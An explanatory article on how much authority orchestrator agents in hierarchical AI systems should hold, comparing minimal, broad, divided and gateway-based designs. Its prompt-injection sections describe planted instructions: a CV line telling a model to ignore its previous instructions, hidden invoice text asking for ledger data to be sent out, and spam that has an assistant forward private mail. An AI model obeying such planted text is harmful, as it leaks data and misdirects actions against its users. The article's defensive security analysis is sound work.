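# Privilege concentration in orchestrator agents of hierarchical AI systems

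## What an orchestrator is and what it means for it to hold authority

In a hierarchical AI system, the orchestrator is the agent that splits a task into parts, assigns them to the agents under it (its workers) and combines their results. Privilege concentration means that much of the system's power to act, for example to read private records or move money, ends up with the orchestrator, either because it holds the power itself or because it directs the agents that do. Designers of these systems disagree about how much authority the orchestrator should have.

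A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop, roughly as Anthropic's December 2024 developers' guide, *Building effective agents*, describes. A tool is an operation, such as a database search or a bank transfer, that the model can request by writing text in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Many tools also need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the bank or database that the caller has permission.

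*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get authority. A user can delegate it, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. With delegated authority, an agent working for a junior clerk can access what the clerk can access. The database agent in *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in orchestrated systems, works this way and cannot retrieve private data that the user may not see. An agent with its own identity has the same access whoever is asking, unless someone adds a further check.

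### One request, from user to workers and back

A hypothetical invoice assistant has an orchestrator and three workers: a ledger agent that reads the company's accounts, a payment agent that pays suppliers, and a mail agent that writes to people outside the company. An employee uploads an invoice from a paper supplier and asks the assistant to pay it if it matches the order, then let the supplier know.

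The orchestrator reads the request and the invoice and breaks the job into steps. It asks the ledger agent for the order with that reference number. The ledger agent queries the accounts with its own credential and reports an unpaid order for the same amount. The orchestrator then sends the payment agent a payee, an account number and a sum. The payment agent makes the transfer and returns a confirmation number. On the orchestrator's instruction, the mail agent writes to the supplier. The orchestrator then tells the employee that the job is done.

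The central model chose those steps after it saw the input, which is how Anthropic distinguishes an orchestrator from a script that runs fixed subtasks in parallel. If the ledger had shown a different amount, the orchestrator might have queried the invoice with the supplier instead of calling the payment agent.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes this kind of hierarchy as a common pattern because it simplifies delegation, retries and the gathering of results. The survey also describes it as easier to oversee than a group of agents that negotiate among themselves, because responsibility is concentrated in one place. Much of the power is concentrated there too, which creates problems.

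The three outcomes that matter in the invoice assistant are reading the ledger, paying a supplier, and sending ledger data outside the company. Reading and paying each take one worker. Sending ledger data out takes two, because the ledger agent cannot write to outsiders and the mail agent cannot read the ledger. The orchestrator can carry text from one worker to the other, which makes a leak possible even though no administrator granted permission for it.

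### Four kinds of power

An orchestrator may have the power to use its own tools, instruct workers, decide what passes between them, and create new workers. Claude Code, a programming agent released by Anthropic, has all four powers, so its manual is useful for seeing how they differ.

Tools are the clearest example of this authority. The invoice orchestrator might hold a read-only key to the ledger so it can check an amount without asking a worker. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual's page on workers, the sample coordinator can read files and run shell commands as well as delegate.

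The agent that writes a worker's orders has the power to instruct it. In Claude Code, the main model writes the task message, even when the user has picked the worker by name. The worker treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction and acts on them within its own permission settings. Under Anthropic's rules, no agent's message can count as the user's approval of a pending request or change a worker's permissions. These limits would not stop an orchestrator from telling the payment agent to make a bad payment that the payment agent's permissions already allow.

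The orchestrator also controls what passes between workers, which is easier to overlook. A Claude Code worker ordinarily starts without the conversation history and returns its result to the main model, which selects what to pass to the next worker. In the invoice assistant, the payment agent gets the account number only from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator copied that number from a forged invoice instead of the ledger, the payment agent has no other source to check it against.

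Designers can remove this control and leave the rest. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode in which a lead agent still creates the other agents and assigns tasks, but those agents message each other directly and the user can talk to any of them. But keeping the information in one place has a security benefit. *OMNI-LEAK* points out that when only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system, an attacker who takes over one worker knows too little to do much damage elsewhere.

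An orchestrator that creates workers can pass authority to agents it is unaware of. A new Claude Code worker inherits almost all the tools of the main conversation unless its definition restricts them, and workers can create further workers down to a fixed depth of five levels. Anthropic's guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes hierarchies in which the supervisor deals only with the leader of a group of workers and is unaware of the delegation below. More workers do not necessarily mean more checks. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) observe in *AuthorityLens* that a newly created agent can become another holder of the same authority, able to use it alone.

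*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations made up of agents, makes a related distinction. "Permission" covers what an agent may read, write or invoke, while "privilege" covers the effects its decisions may have, such as approving or publishing something, creating an agent or granting access. The paper argues that hiding data cannot make a high-privilege agent safe, because the agent has to inspect a case to decide it. For example, an orchestrator that approves payments needs to see at least part of the invoice, the order or both.

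### Direct and realised authority

Direct authority is what an agent can do with its own tools and credentials. Realised authority is what it can bring about by any route the system allows, including through other agents.

The distinction between permission and authority predates language models. Miller and Shapiro drew it for ordinary programs in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even though his permissions haven't changed. His authority depends on how Alice behaves as well as on who has which permissions.

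The same is true of the invoice assistant. Suppose its orchestrator has no tools and can only send messages to workers. It has no direct authority over the ledger, the bank or the mail server. If the workers carry out every request, its realised authority covers all three. If the payment agent rejects any payee who is not on an approved list, the orchestrator's realised authority shrinks, although its own permissions haven't changed. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds the case of an agent that cannot see sensitive data but can approve another agent's or person's access to it, which a review of individual permissions would also miss. Researchers have begun to measure realised authority in working products, and the results often differ from what the settings suggest.

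### Least privilege and separation of duties

Here, a permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading the ledger. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its job needs. The rule dates from the 1970s but is rarely followed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Those figures describe cloud accounts and scripts, whose jobs someone could in principle specify in advance, whereas an orchestrator's job changes with each request.

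Recent guidance ties permissions to the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that an agent have only the capabilities its current task requires, that these adjust as the task evolves, and that any increase require explicit authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this rule into levels. An administrator can control which tools the payment agent sees, whether it can use the payment tool at the current step, which supplier and sum a call can specify, and how much account data the tool returns to the model. At the remaining level, delegation, a worker should not receive broader authority than its subtask requires. One level is not enough because limiting the payment agent to a single tool does little if that tool accepts any payee and any sum.

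Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and saw an enormous difference between the two. An orchestrator without tools easily meets the rule if it means least permission, but may fail badly if it means least authority. Much of the argument over orchestrators depends on which meaning people have in mind.

Separation of duties requires a sensitive task to involve two or more parties with different permissions. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a bank. In one version, a case handler can pay compensation to a client directly. In the other, the case handler can only request the payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so the bank can still pay but neither of them can do it alone. The two-person rule, under which two authorised people must both take part before an action can happen, is closely related. Least privilege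 is about how few permissions each agent can have, while separation of duties is about how many agents it should take to do something the system as a whole must be able to do.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in data that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

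A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Unlike a database, which can keep commands and data strictly apart, it has no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and data such as a candidate's CV. For this reason, David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy.

A confused deputy is a component that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), illustrated the problem with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so the company gave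 it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare's engineers tried adding a command to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy was persuaded instead by capabilities. A capability is a single object that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the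 billing file would not have one for it.

The paper supplier's invoice could include a request, in pale grey text at the foot, to send a list of all open accounts to a certain address. The orchestrator would read this with the rest of the invoice, take it for part of the job, get the list from the ledger agent and give it to the mail agent. Each worker would use only a permission it properly holds, but the supplier would receive ledger data it had no right to see.

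A malicious instruction can also reach the orchestrator indirectly, when a worker reads a file that contains it and repeats it in a report. Claude Code scans workers' reports for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks what it finds. But Anthropic warns that the scan does not judge whether content is malicious and does not replace restricting what a worker can access.

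Hardy's remedy only partly applies here. A capability can specify which account the payment agent may pay, but it cannot make the orchestrator distinguish an employee's wishes from a supplier's when both arrive as text. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but awkward for an invoice assistant. Suppliers are not allowed to read the company's ledger or order payments from its bank, so an orchestrator that has just read a supplier's invoice could do neither, even though the company wants it to do both.

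### Four answers for the invoice assistant

Designers have proposed four answers to how much authority an orchestrator should hold. Under minimal authority, the invoice orchestrator would plan the work and write instructions, but have no access of its own to the ledger, the bank or the mail server. Under broad authority, it would have that access itself or freely direct the workers that do, so it could finish processing an unusual invoice. Under divided authority, it could start a payment or a message containing ledger data, but a second agent with different permissions would have to approve it before it went out. The fourth answer leaves the decision to a gateway, a component outside the agents that all their requests pass through. The gateway would check identity and permissions each time an agent tried to read the ledger, pay a supplier or write to an outsider.

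## The case for an orchestrator with minimal authority

Designers who favour minimal authority want the orchestrator to route work and hold few tools or none. They start from the principle of least privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied to programs as well as people. A program with few privileges does less damage when it fails or an attacker takes it over. With fewer privileged programs, there are also fewer chances for unplanned interactions between them.

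On this view, an orchestrator needs very little authority to do its job. The invoice orchestrator has to know that a ledger agent exists and what it can look up, but it doesn't need the ledger's password. Trent (2026), in *A Minimal Production Checklist for Multi-Agent Systems*, tells developers that permissions should be "the intersection, not the union". In Trent's example, one agent reads tickets and another updates them, and neither should get both permissions just because they work together. Taken literally, the intersection of those two sets is empty, but Trent's point is that they should stay separate. An orchestrator that holds every worker's credentials so that it can step in when one fails has the union of their permissions.

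### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a free program that implements SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer over a network. In its older design, the process that served each connection kept superuser privileges, which gave it control of the whole machine, until the connection ended. It needed those privileges for only a few operations, such as opening a terminal for the user. But the same process also interpreted whatever a stranger sent it, so one exploitable bug in that code could give an attacker control of the machine.

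Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server process in two. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, and a small parent, the monitor, keeps the privileges. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and has an empty directory as its file system. It requests privileged operations from the monitor, which checks each request against a table of those allowed at that stage of the login. Some requests are allowed only once. If the child requests anything outside the table, the monitor shuts down. The monitor never gives the child the server's private key, only signatures made with it.

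An attacker who takes over the child before login therefore gains very little. Provos and colleagues found that the split fully contained bugs that had led to break-ins on earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some unknown when they built it. They also found that it caused no noticeable slowdown. They thought errors were inevitable in any complex program, so they designed the split to limit what an attacker could do after finding one.

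### The agent that reads the most

The argument for a weak orchestrator is that the agent most likely to read text planted by an attacker should have the least power to act on it. That agent is the orchestrator, because it reads the user's request and every worker's report, while each worker reads only its own kind of source.

An orchestrator's exposure to planted instructions adds up across its workers. Suppose it has ten workers, and each has an independent 2% chance of returning a report that contains a planted instruction. The chance that the orchestrator reads at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice the chances won't be independent, and a worker that returns only a number passes on less than one that returns a page of text. But when workers repeat what they read, the orchestrator is at least as exposed as the most exposed of them. In its *Design principles*, Amazon Web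 Services tells developers to treat messages between agents as untrusted input, just like text from users and tools.

The comparison with OpenSSH is weaker for the workers. OpenSSH's monitor is ordinary code with a fixed list of acceptable requests, whereas a worker is usually another language model, built to do what the orchestrator asks. Taking away the orchestrator's tools reproduces only half of the OpenSSH design. The other half is a check on the orchestrator's requests that an attacker can't persuade to approve them.

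### Planning before reading

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a "plan-then-execute" pattern that comes close to an orchestrator with no authority. A planner writes out all the steps of a job, and an executor then carries them out one at a time. The planner may need no tools. If it does, Del Rosario and colleagues would limit it to tools such as one that lists the executor's tools.

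The protection comes mainly from finishing the plan before any tool returns outside data. An instruction hidden in a web page may still corrupt the content of a later step, but it can't add a step or call a tool that the plan doesn't include. Del Rosario and colleagues contrast this with an agent that chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, which gives an attacker a new opening with every result.

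They also restrict the executor to the tool its current step requires. Their example is a plan to calculate a total and then email it. During the calculation, the executor has a calculator but no access to email, so it can't follow a planted instruction to send a message.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the data an agent handles while following it. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it while following its plan correctly. They therefore recommend further controls, including checks on the data that tools return and human approval for financial transactions.

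In the invoice assistant, the employee uploads the invoice along with the request, so a planner that reads both has read the supplier's hidden text before writing the first step. One remedy in the guide is to use two models. A "quarantined" model, whose only job is to read the untrusted document, returns data in a strict format, and the privileged planner receives only that data. For an invoice, the format might be a payee, an account number and a sum. A hidden request to send out the list of open accounts doesn't fit in any of those fields, though a forged account number does.

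The pattern is also less flexible. If the ledger shows a different amount from the invoice, a fixed plan can't handle the mismatch unless it already includes a step for it. Del Rosario and colleagues allow for planners that revise their plans when a step fails, but a planner that reads a worker's report before revising is exposed to outside text again. The invoice orchestrator chooses its next step based on incoming results, so the pattern would only partly protect it.

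Besides improving security, building agents this way saves time and money. The planner usually runs on a large, expensive model, and the system calls it only once or twice per job while cheaper models or ordinary code do the steps.

### Supervisors and workers in current practice

Other designs divide tools among workers for reasons that have little to do with attackers. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a drug discovery system in which a supervisor writes a short plan and delegates the steps to workers. Ordinary code limits each worker to the tools for its role, a method the paper calls hard-coded tool filtering. In the mode meant for production, a worker that searches the literature can't start a computationally intensive simulation of how a molecule binds to a protein. A debugging mode gives workers the full set of tools.

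Cao and colleagues want the filters to stop roles from overlapping and to protect costly computing resources. They give each worker its own context window (the text a model can consider at once) to limit how much text the system has to process. They do not say that the supervisor has no tools. It reads the result of each step before deciding whether to continue, stop or change the plan, and each worker receives the results of earlier steps. *Mozi* is good evidence that developers can restrict tools by role in a working system. It doesn't show that such a system resists prompt injection, since an instruction planted in one worker's result could reach both the supervisor and the next worker.

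Orchestrators in coding products can have considerably more power. Claude Code's sample coordinator, for instance, can run shell commands. Its workers have separate contexts, which keeps long search results out of the main conversation but doesn't limit what the coordinator can do with those commands.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns developers against the "everything agent", a single agent with many tools, broad permissions and loosely defined responsibilities. It advises them to build narrow agents and orchestrate them to produce complex behaviour. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, gives an example of this structure, in which an orchestrator checks whether a request is in scope and passes it to specialist agents, which query company data and run code in an isolated environment.

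Microsoft has published sample permissions that would suit the invoice assistant's workers. An invoice-review agent gets its own identity and can read one approved invoice from one storage container. It can't list, upload, overwrite or delete files, and it may make at most 20 reads per run. Microsoft advises developers to offer a tool that fetches an invoice rather than one that runs any database query, and to enforce the limits outside the model, because an agent prompted not to delete data can still delete it.

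A set of narrow roles can still add up to broad power. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft recommends that services check identity, role and scope on every call instead of trusting the orchestrator. This would provide some of the checking that OpenSSH's monitor does.

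Microsoft's guidance on agent identities gives the orchestrator and each group of workers separate identities and permissions, so that a break-in at one group doesn't expose the others. In one variant, the orchestrator creates a temporary identity for a job and deletes it afterwards. A stolen identity then soon becomes useless, but the orchestrator can now create identities, which is much more authority than routing work requires.

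AWS recommends similar separation. *Secure multi-agent orchestration* advises narrow permissions for the software that coordinates agents and treats broad ones as a sign of an immature system. AWS's page on trust boundaries between agents advises developers to sort agents into zones by risk and to have workers accept instructions only from coordinators whose identity they have verified. Verification would stop another agent from posing as the invoice orchestrator, but the real orchestrator would pass the check even when relaying a supplier's hidden instruction. AWS also recommends rules at the tools themselves, which can block a call even after one agent has reached another's tools.

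None of this guidance requires an orchestrator without tools. It supports a narrow orchestrator and narrow workers, with checks between them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent's power by saying it should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three and the agent can't restart with a fresh context window, it needs supervision, either by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

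Meta's main example is an email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer could stop it by removing any one of them. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person approve messages to anyone outside a trusted list.

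Meta describes the rule for single agents, and it is harder to apply when one agent directs others. Every worker in the invoice assistant satisfies the rule if we count only what each agent reads directly from outside the company.

| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or contacts outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | No | Yes | No |
| Payment agent | No | Yes | Yes |
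| Mail agent | No | No | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Yes, in the invoice | Yes, through the ledger agent | Yes, through the payment and mail agents |

The orchestrator has all three properties even though it holds no tools, because its realised authority includes what its workers will do for it. An orchestrator combines the work of specialists, so it tends to collect their properties too, and each new worker may supply one that was missing.

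Removing a property from the invoice orchestrator is also awkward, because it has to process invoices, which outsiders write, and compare them with the ledger. That leaves the third property, its ability to make payments and send messages. The company could restrict payments to approved suppliers' known accounts and messages to a fixed template, or have an employee confirm each one. Narrow permissions and approval requests reduce how much work gets completed and take up human attention, which is the usual complaint against them.

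Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It could browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would suit an orchestrator that gathers information and reports to an employee, but not the invoice assistant, which has to make a payment at the end.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not as complete protection. Users may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule isn't meant to deal with an agent's own mistakes or with excessive privileges.

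### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail, a mail server that more than a million machines on the internet were running by 2007. In 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole in it, and ten years later nobody had collected. So it is a little surprising that *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) calls least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and lists it among the distractions from real security work.

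Bernstein objects that taking privileges away from a program may limit the damage from a security hole but almost never fixes the hole. One example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up website addresses. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the disk. The confinement worked as intended, but an attacker who used a bug to take control of the helper could still alter every address Netscape looked up afterwards and steal the user's web connections, so someone still had to fix the bug.

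Bernstein preferred to write fewer bugs, write less code, and reduce the amount of *trusted* code, meaning code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. One way to make code untrusted is to restrict the data it handles. For example, the part of a mail server that extracts an address from a message could be allowed to see only that message and to affect the rest of the system only by returning one piece of text. An attacker who took control of it could choose the address it returned, but the person who wrote the message could do that anyway.

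This is a serious objection to the tool-free orchestrator, which looks a lot like the Netscape helper. The orchestrator can't access the bank or the ledger, but the account number for every payment passes through it. It is still trusted code by Bernstein's definition, and experiments in which planners without tools did harm also support the objection.

The main reply to Bernstein is that nobody knows how to fix prompt injection. He could find a bug in qmail and remove it, but Meta, like David C, sees no such fix for prompt injection at present and calls it an unsolved weakness in all large language models. When a vulnerability can't be fixed, limiting the damage is worth much more than it was for a mail server. The OpenSSH result also counts against Bernstein, since the split limited the damage from bugs that nobody yet knew to fix.

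*Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité* (Bortzmeyer, 2010) also criticizes Bernstein for comparing qmail only with Sendmail, an older mail server with a long record of security holes, and ignoring Postfix, Exim and Courier. A fair test of the principle would have included Postfix in particular, because its developers built it around privilege separation.

The two sides disagree less than Bernstein's language suggests. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN pointed out that dividing a program into tight compartments, so that only bugs in a few inner ones matter for security, seems to be what Bernstein was asking for. Provos and colleagues likewise wanted less code to run with privileges. Bernstein also demands that the exposed part be unable to do harm through the data it handles, as well as through the files and devices it can open.

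In the invoice assistant, the orchestrator would name the supplier and the payment agent would look up the account number in the company's own register, so a forged invoice could no longer redirect the money to a new account. The orchestrator could still pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice, unless the payment agent also checks for an unpaid order of the same amount.

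## The case for an orchestrator with broad authority

The opposite proposal is to give the orchestrator all the authority a task requires and have it lend each worker a part. Although the orchestrator's authority is broad, this applies least privilege strictly to the workers. A payment agent, for example, would borrow permission to pay one supplier for one job and lose it when the job ends, instead of having its own permission to pay suppliers at any hour, whoever asks.

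Lending permissions also solves part of the confused deputy problem, much as Hardy's capabilities do. A stranger can't trick a payment agent into misusing a permission it doesn't have, because whoever requests a transfer has to supply the permission too. The orchestrator can still be tricked this way because it does hold the permissions.

### Why the orchestrator ends up with the union

Attenuation is the rule that permissions may shrink at each step of a delegation chain but never grow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes it in a Google DeepMind framework for agents that delegate to other agents. An agent that passes on part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part needs, so an attacker who takes over one worker doesn't get the delegating agent's other permissions.

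They suggest enforcing this with tokens based on macaroons, which any holder can add restrictions to but not remove them from. In their example, an agent with access to files on Google Drive gives a worker a read-only token for one project's folder. If that worker delegates in turn, it can restrict the token further, perhaps to a single file.

The rule has a consequence for the agent at the top. Let P(O) be the orchestrator's permissions, P(i) the permissions it lends to worker i, and N(i) the permissions worker i needs. The worker can do its job only if N(i) ⊆ P(i), and attenuation requires that P(i) ⊆ P(O). So P(O) contains N(i) for every worker, which means that

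N(1) ∪ N(2) ∪ … ∪ N(n) ⊆ P(O).

The orchestrator must hold at least every privilege that any of its workers needs. This remains true with extra layers, because a worker that lends privileges to others must hold every privilege they need, and the orchestrator must hold all of those as well.

In the invoice assistant, the ledger agent needs to read one order, the payment agent to pay one supplier up to the amount of that order, and the mail agent to write to the same supplier. The orchestrator must hold all three permissions to delegate them, so a hidden instruction in an invoice could make it leak the order without any worker's help. Trent advised against combining permissions this way, but attenuation makes it unavoidable.

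The orchestrator also has to hold some permissions that it may never use. The employee wants the invoice paid only if it matches the order, and nobody knows whether it does until the ledger agent reports. The original grant has to include permission to pay, because otherwise the orchestrator would have to interrupt the employee for every invoice that matches.

Attenuation limits each permission an orchestrator delegates, but not the total. If an orchestrator that may pay up to £5,000 per transfer delegated that permission ten times, £50,000 could leave the account without any delegation breaking the rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by checking authority before a transaction goes ahead and reserving each sum in advance against two limits, one per transaction and one on the total.

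South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user grant the orchestrator its authority by signing a delegation token. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues the token. It refers to the identities of both user and agent, limits what the agent may do, and includes either an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn it. Any service that trusts the identity provider can verify the token.

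South and colleagues extend those limits to further agents. In their example, a user asks a project management agent for financial data. That agent forwards the request to an accounting agent, with a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a more exact version of the authorisation, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and either the user or the project management agent approves it. They want this version in a structured format that ordinary software can enforce, because they consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to rely on.

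### One writer with the whole context

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes a different argument for broad authority that has little to do with security. Walden Yan, one of its founders, presented it in the June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan's reasoning also appears in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan about coding agents.

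Yan gives the example of building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator asks one worker to build a background with green pipes and another to build the bird. Because each worker knows only what the orchestrator has told it, the first produces something that looks like a Mario game, and the second produces a bird from a different game.

Sending the workers more information fixes some of this. Yan would give them everything the main agent has seen and done, including the files it read and the answers it received. But two workers running at the same time still can't see each other's choices. Every action involves small decisions about style or how pieces of code should connect, and nobody writes most of them down. If two agents make the same decision differently, someone has to repair the result. Yan's more reliable alternative is to work in sequence, so whoever acts next knows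 everything that has happened so far.

The invoice assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the invoice is for £1,000 and the supplier owes the company a £100 credit for damaged paper. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to settle up with the supplier and the mail agent to confirm that the company has accepted the invoice. The payment agent deducts the credit and sends £900, while the mail agent tells the supplier to expect £1,000. Both agents followed their instructions and stayed within their permissions, but they separately decided the same question, whether to deduct the credit from this payment.

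Yan also discusses some code editors that have used a capable model to describe a change in words and a simpler model to edit the file. Yan blames this split for many of the faulty edits that users complain about, because the first model leaves out a detail and the second doesn't know enough to supply it. An orchestrator without tools depends on its workers in much the same way.

When an agent works in sequence, the text it must consider keeps growing until it no longer fits in its context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the parts worth keeping. Yan also accepts read-only workers, for example to search a large codebase, although even these can return contradictory reports that the main agent has to reconcile.

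Cognition has since revised its position, announcing in April 2026 that it had built several multi-agent designs into Devin (Cognition, 2026). On its website, the company summarises the new rule as agents that "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may advise but the changes come from a single thread of work.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the revised argument, describes a pair of agents that follow this rule. One writes code and the other reviews it without seeing the first agent's conversation or instructions. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The coding agent then decides which findings to act on, because it knows what the user asked for. So Cognition now thinks limited context can help an agent that reviews work, though it still wants the agent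 that makes changes to have full context.

Another of Cognition's designs is harder to reconcile with the single-writer rule. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that splits up a large job and assigns the parts to other Devins working in parallel. Each has its own isolated virtual machine, with a terminal and a browser, and can run commands and tests. The coordinator can message, pause or terminate them, and it resolves any conflicts between their results. Cognition says it divides the work because an agent handling too much in one session loses focus. The design fits the rule if "writes" means changes to the shared code, since each worker changes only its own copy until the coordinator combines the results. A company can't do the same with payments, because once two agents have each paid the supplier, the coordinator can notice the conflict but can't remove it by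 merging their results.

Other evidence suggests that the argument applies mainly to writing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites an internal test at Anthropic in which a team of research agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Research is mostly reading, and two agents that read different documents don't make incompatible changes.

Even for writing, Cognition's case supports having one writer more clearly than giving that writer broad permissions. The invoice assistant already has only one agent that can pay. The company could give that agent the invoice, the order and the credit note, and leave the orchestrator with no access to the bank. Yan also prefers to give an agent very general tools, such as a command shell that can do almost anything on a computer, but that is a separate preference, since a single writer could work with one narrow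 tool.

The conflict with the security argument for a weak orchestrator is harder to resolve. Cognition argues that the agent that acts should have read everything relevant, because it will then make better decisions. Under the security argument, the agent that reads the most untrusted text should have the least power. In the invoice assistant these are the same agent, and giving the payment agent the full invoice would expose it to the same hidden instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues' quarantined model would keep out the hidden text, but it would also keep out any note about a credit.

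### One holder to audit, revoke and blame

When something goes wrong in a long chain of agents, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect a user to check every agent several steps down. They propose that responsibility follow the chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the job to C, then B answers to A for C's work, even if C was at fault. B may have a claim against C, but it is up to B to pursue it.

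They also propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in a delegation chain. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything its workers do or stop and ask the human for new authority. An orchestrator that holds the whole grant of authority is a natural place for a firebreak. The employee would deal with one agent, which would have to collect evidence that each worker had done its part.

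Software can't pay damages, so a person or a company has to be liable. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible. A company that deploys the invoice assistant would probably be treated the same way, however it divides permissions among its agents. A single grant would mainly help the company find out afterwards which employee had authorised what, and what to change.

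Easier revocation is the strongest part of this argument. If every worker's token derives from the orchestrator's, a service can withdraw them all by cancelling the original. Tomašev and colleagues want this to happen automatically when an agent starts behaving suspiciously. If each worker has its own standing credential, an administrator has to find and cancel each one, and may miss some.

The advantage for auditing depends on how the orchestrator delegates its authority. If it gives the payment agent a copy of its own credential, the bank's log will list the orchestrator for every transfer, so an auditor can't tell which worker made it. A better token would identify both the employee and the worker, and existing standards allow this. But McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that these standards have no consistent way to represent delegation across different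 types of token, so two services may record the same chain of delegation differently.

A central orchestrator can see the whole job and reassign work when a worker fails, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck as the number of workers grows. They prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for tasks. Their framework therefore supports attenuation but not a single powerful coordinator, although any agent in such a market that takes on a whole job and delegates parts of it still needs the combined permissions for that job. Making blame easy to assign also does not prevent losses, and experiments are needed to show how well central coordination contains errors before they do damage.

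### Requesting authority without holding it

The main objection to the delegation argument is that a worker doesn't have to get its permission from the orchestrator. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user at another, as when someone lets a calendar application read their travel bookings. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension called token exchange, which lets a service trade one token for another. The invoice assistant could use it as follows.

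1. The employee logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that identifies the employee but doesn't work at the bank.
2. The orchestrator sends this token to the payment agent along with its instructions.
3. The payment agent proves its own identity to an authorisation server, presents the employee's token and asks for one that the bank will accept.
4. The server checks both identities against the company's policy. The employee's token can specify which agent may act for the employee, and the server can refuse any other.
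5. The server gives the payment agent a short-lived token for the bank, and the payment agent makes the transfer.

The orchestrator never holds a credential the bank would accept. The payment agent must make the request in the third step because the server returns the new token to whichever agent requests it. If the orchestrator made the request on the payment agent's behalf, it would receive the bank token.

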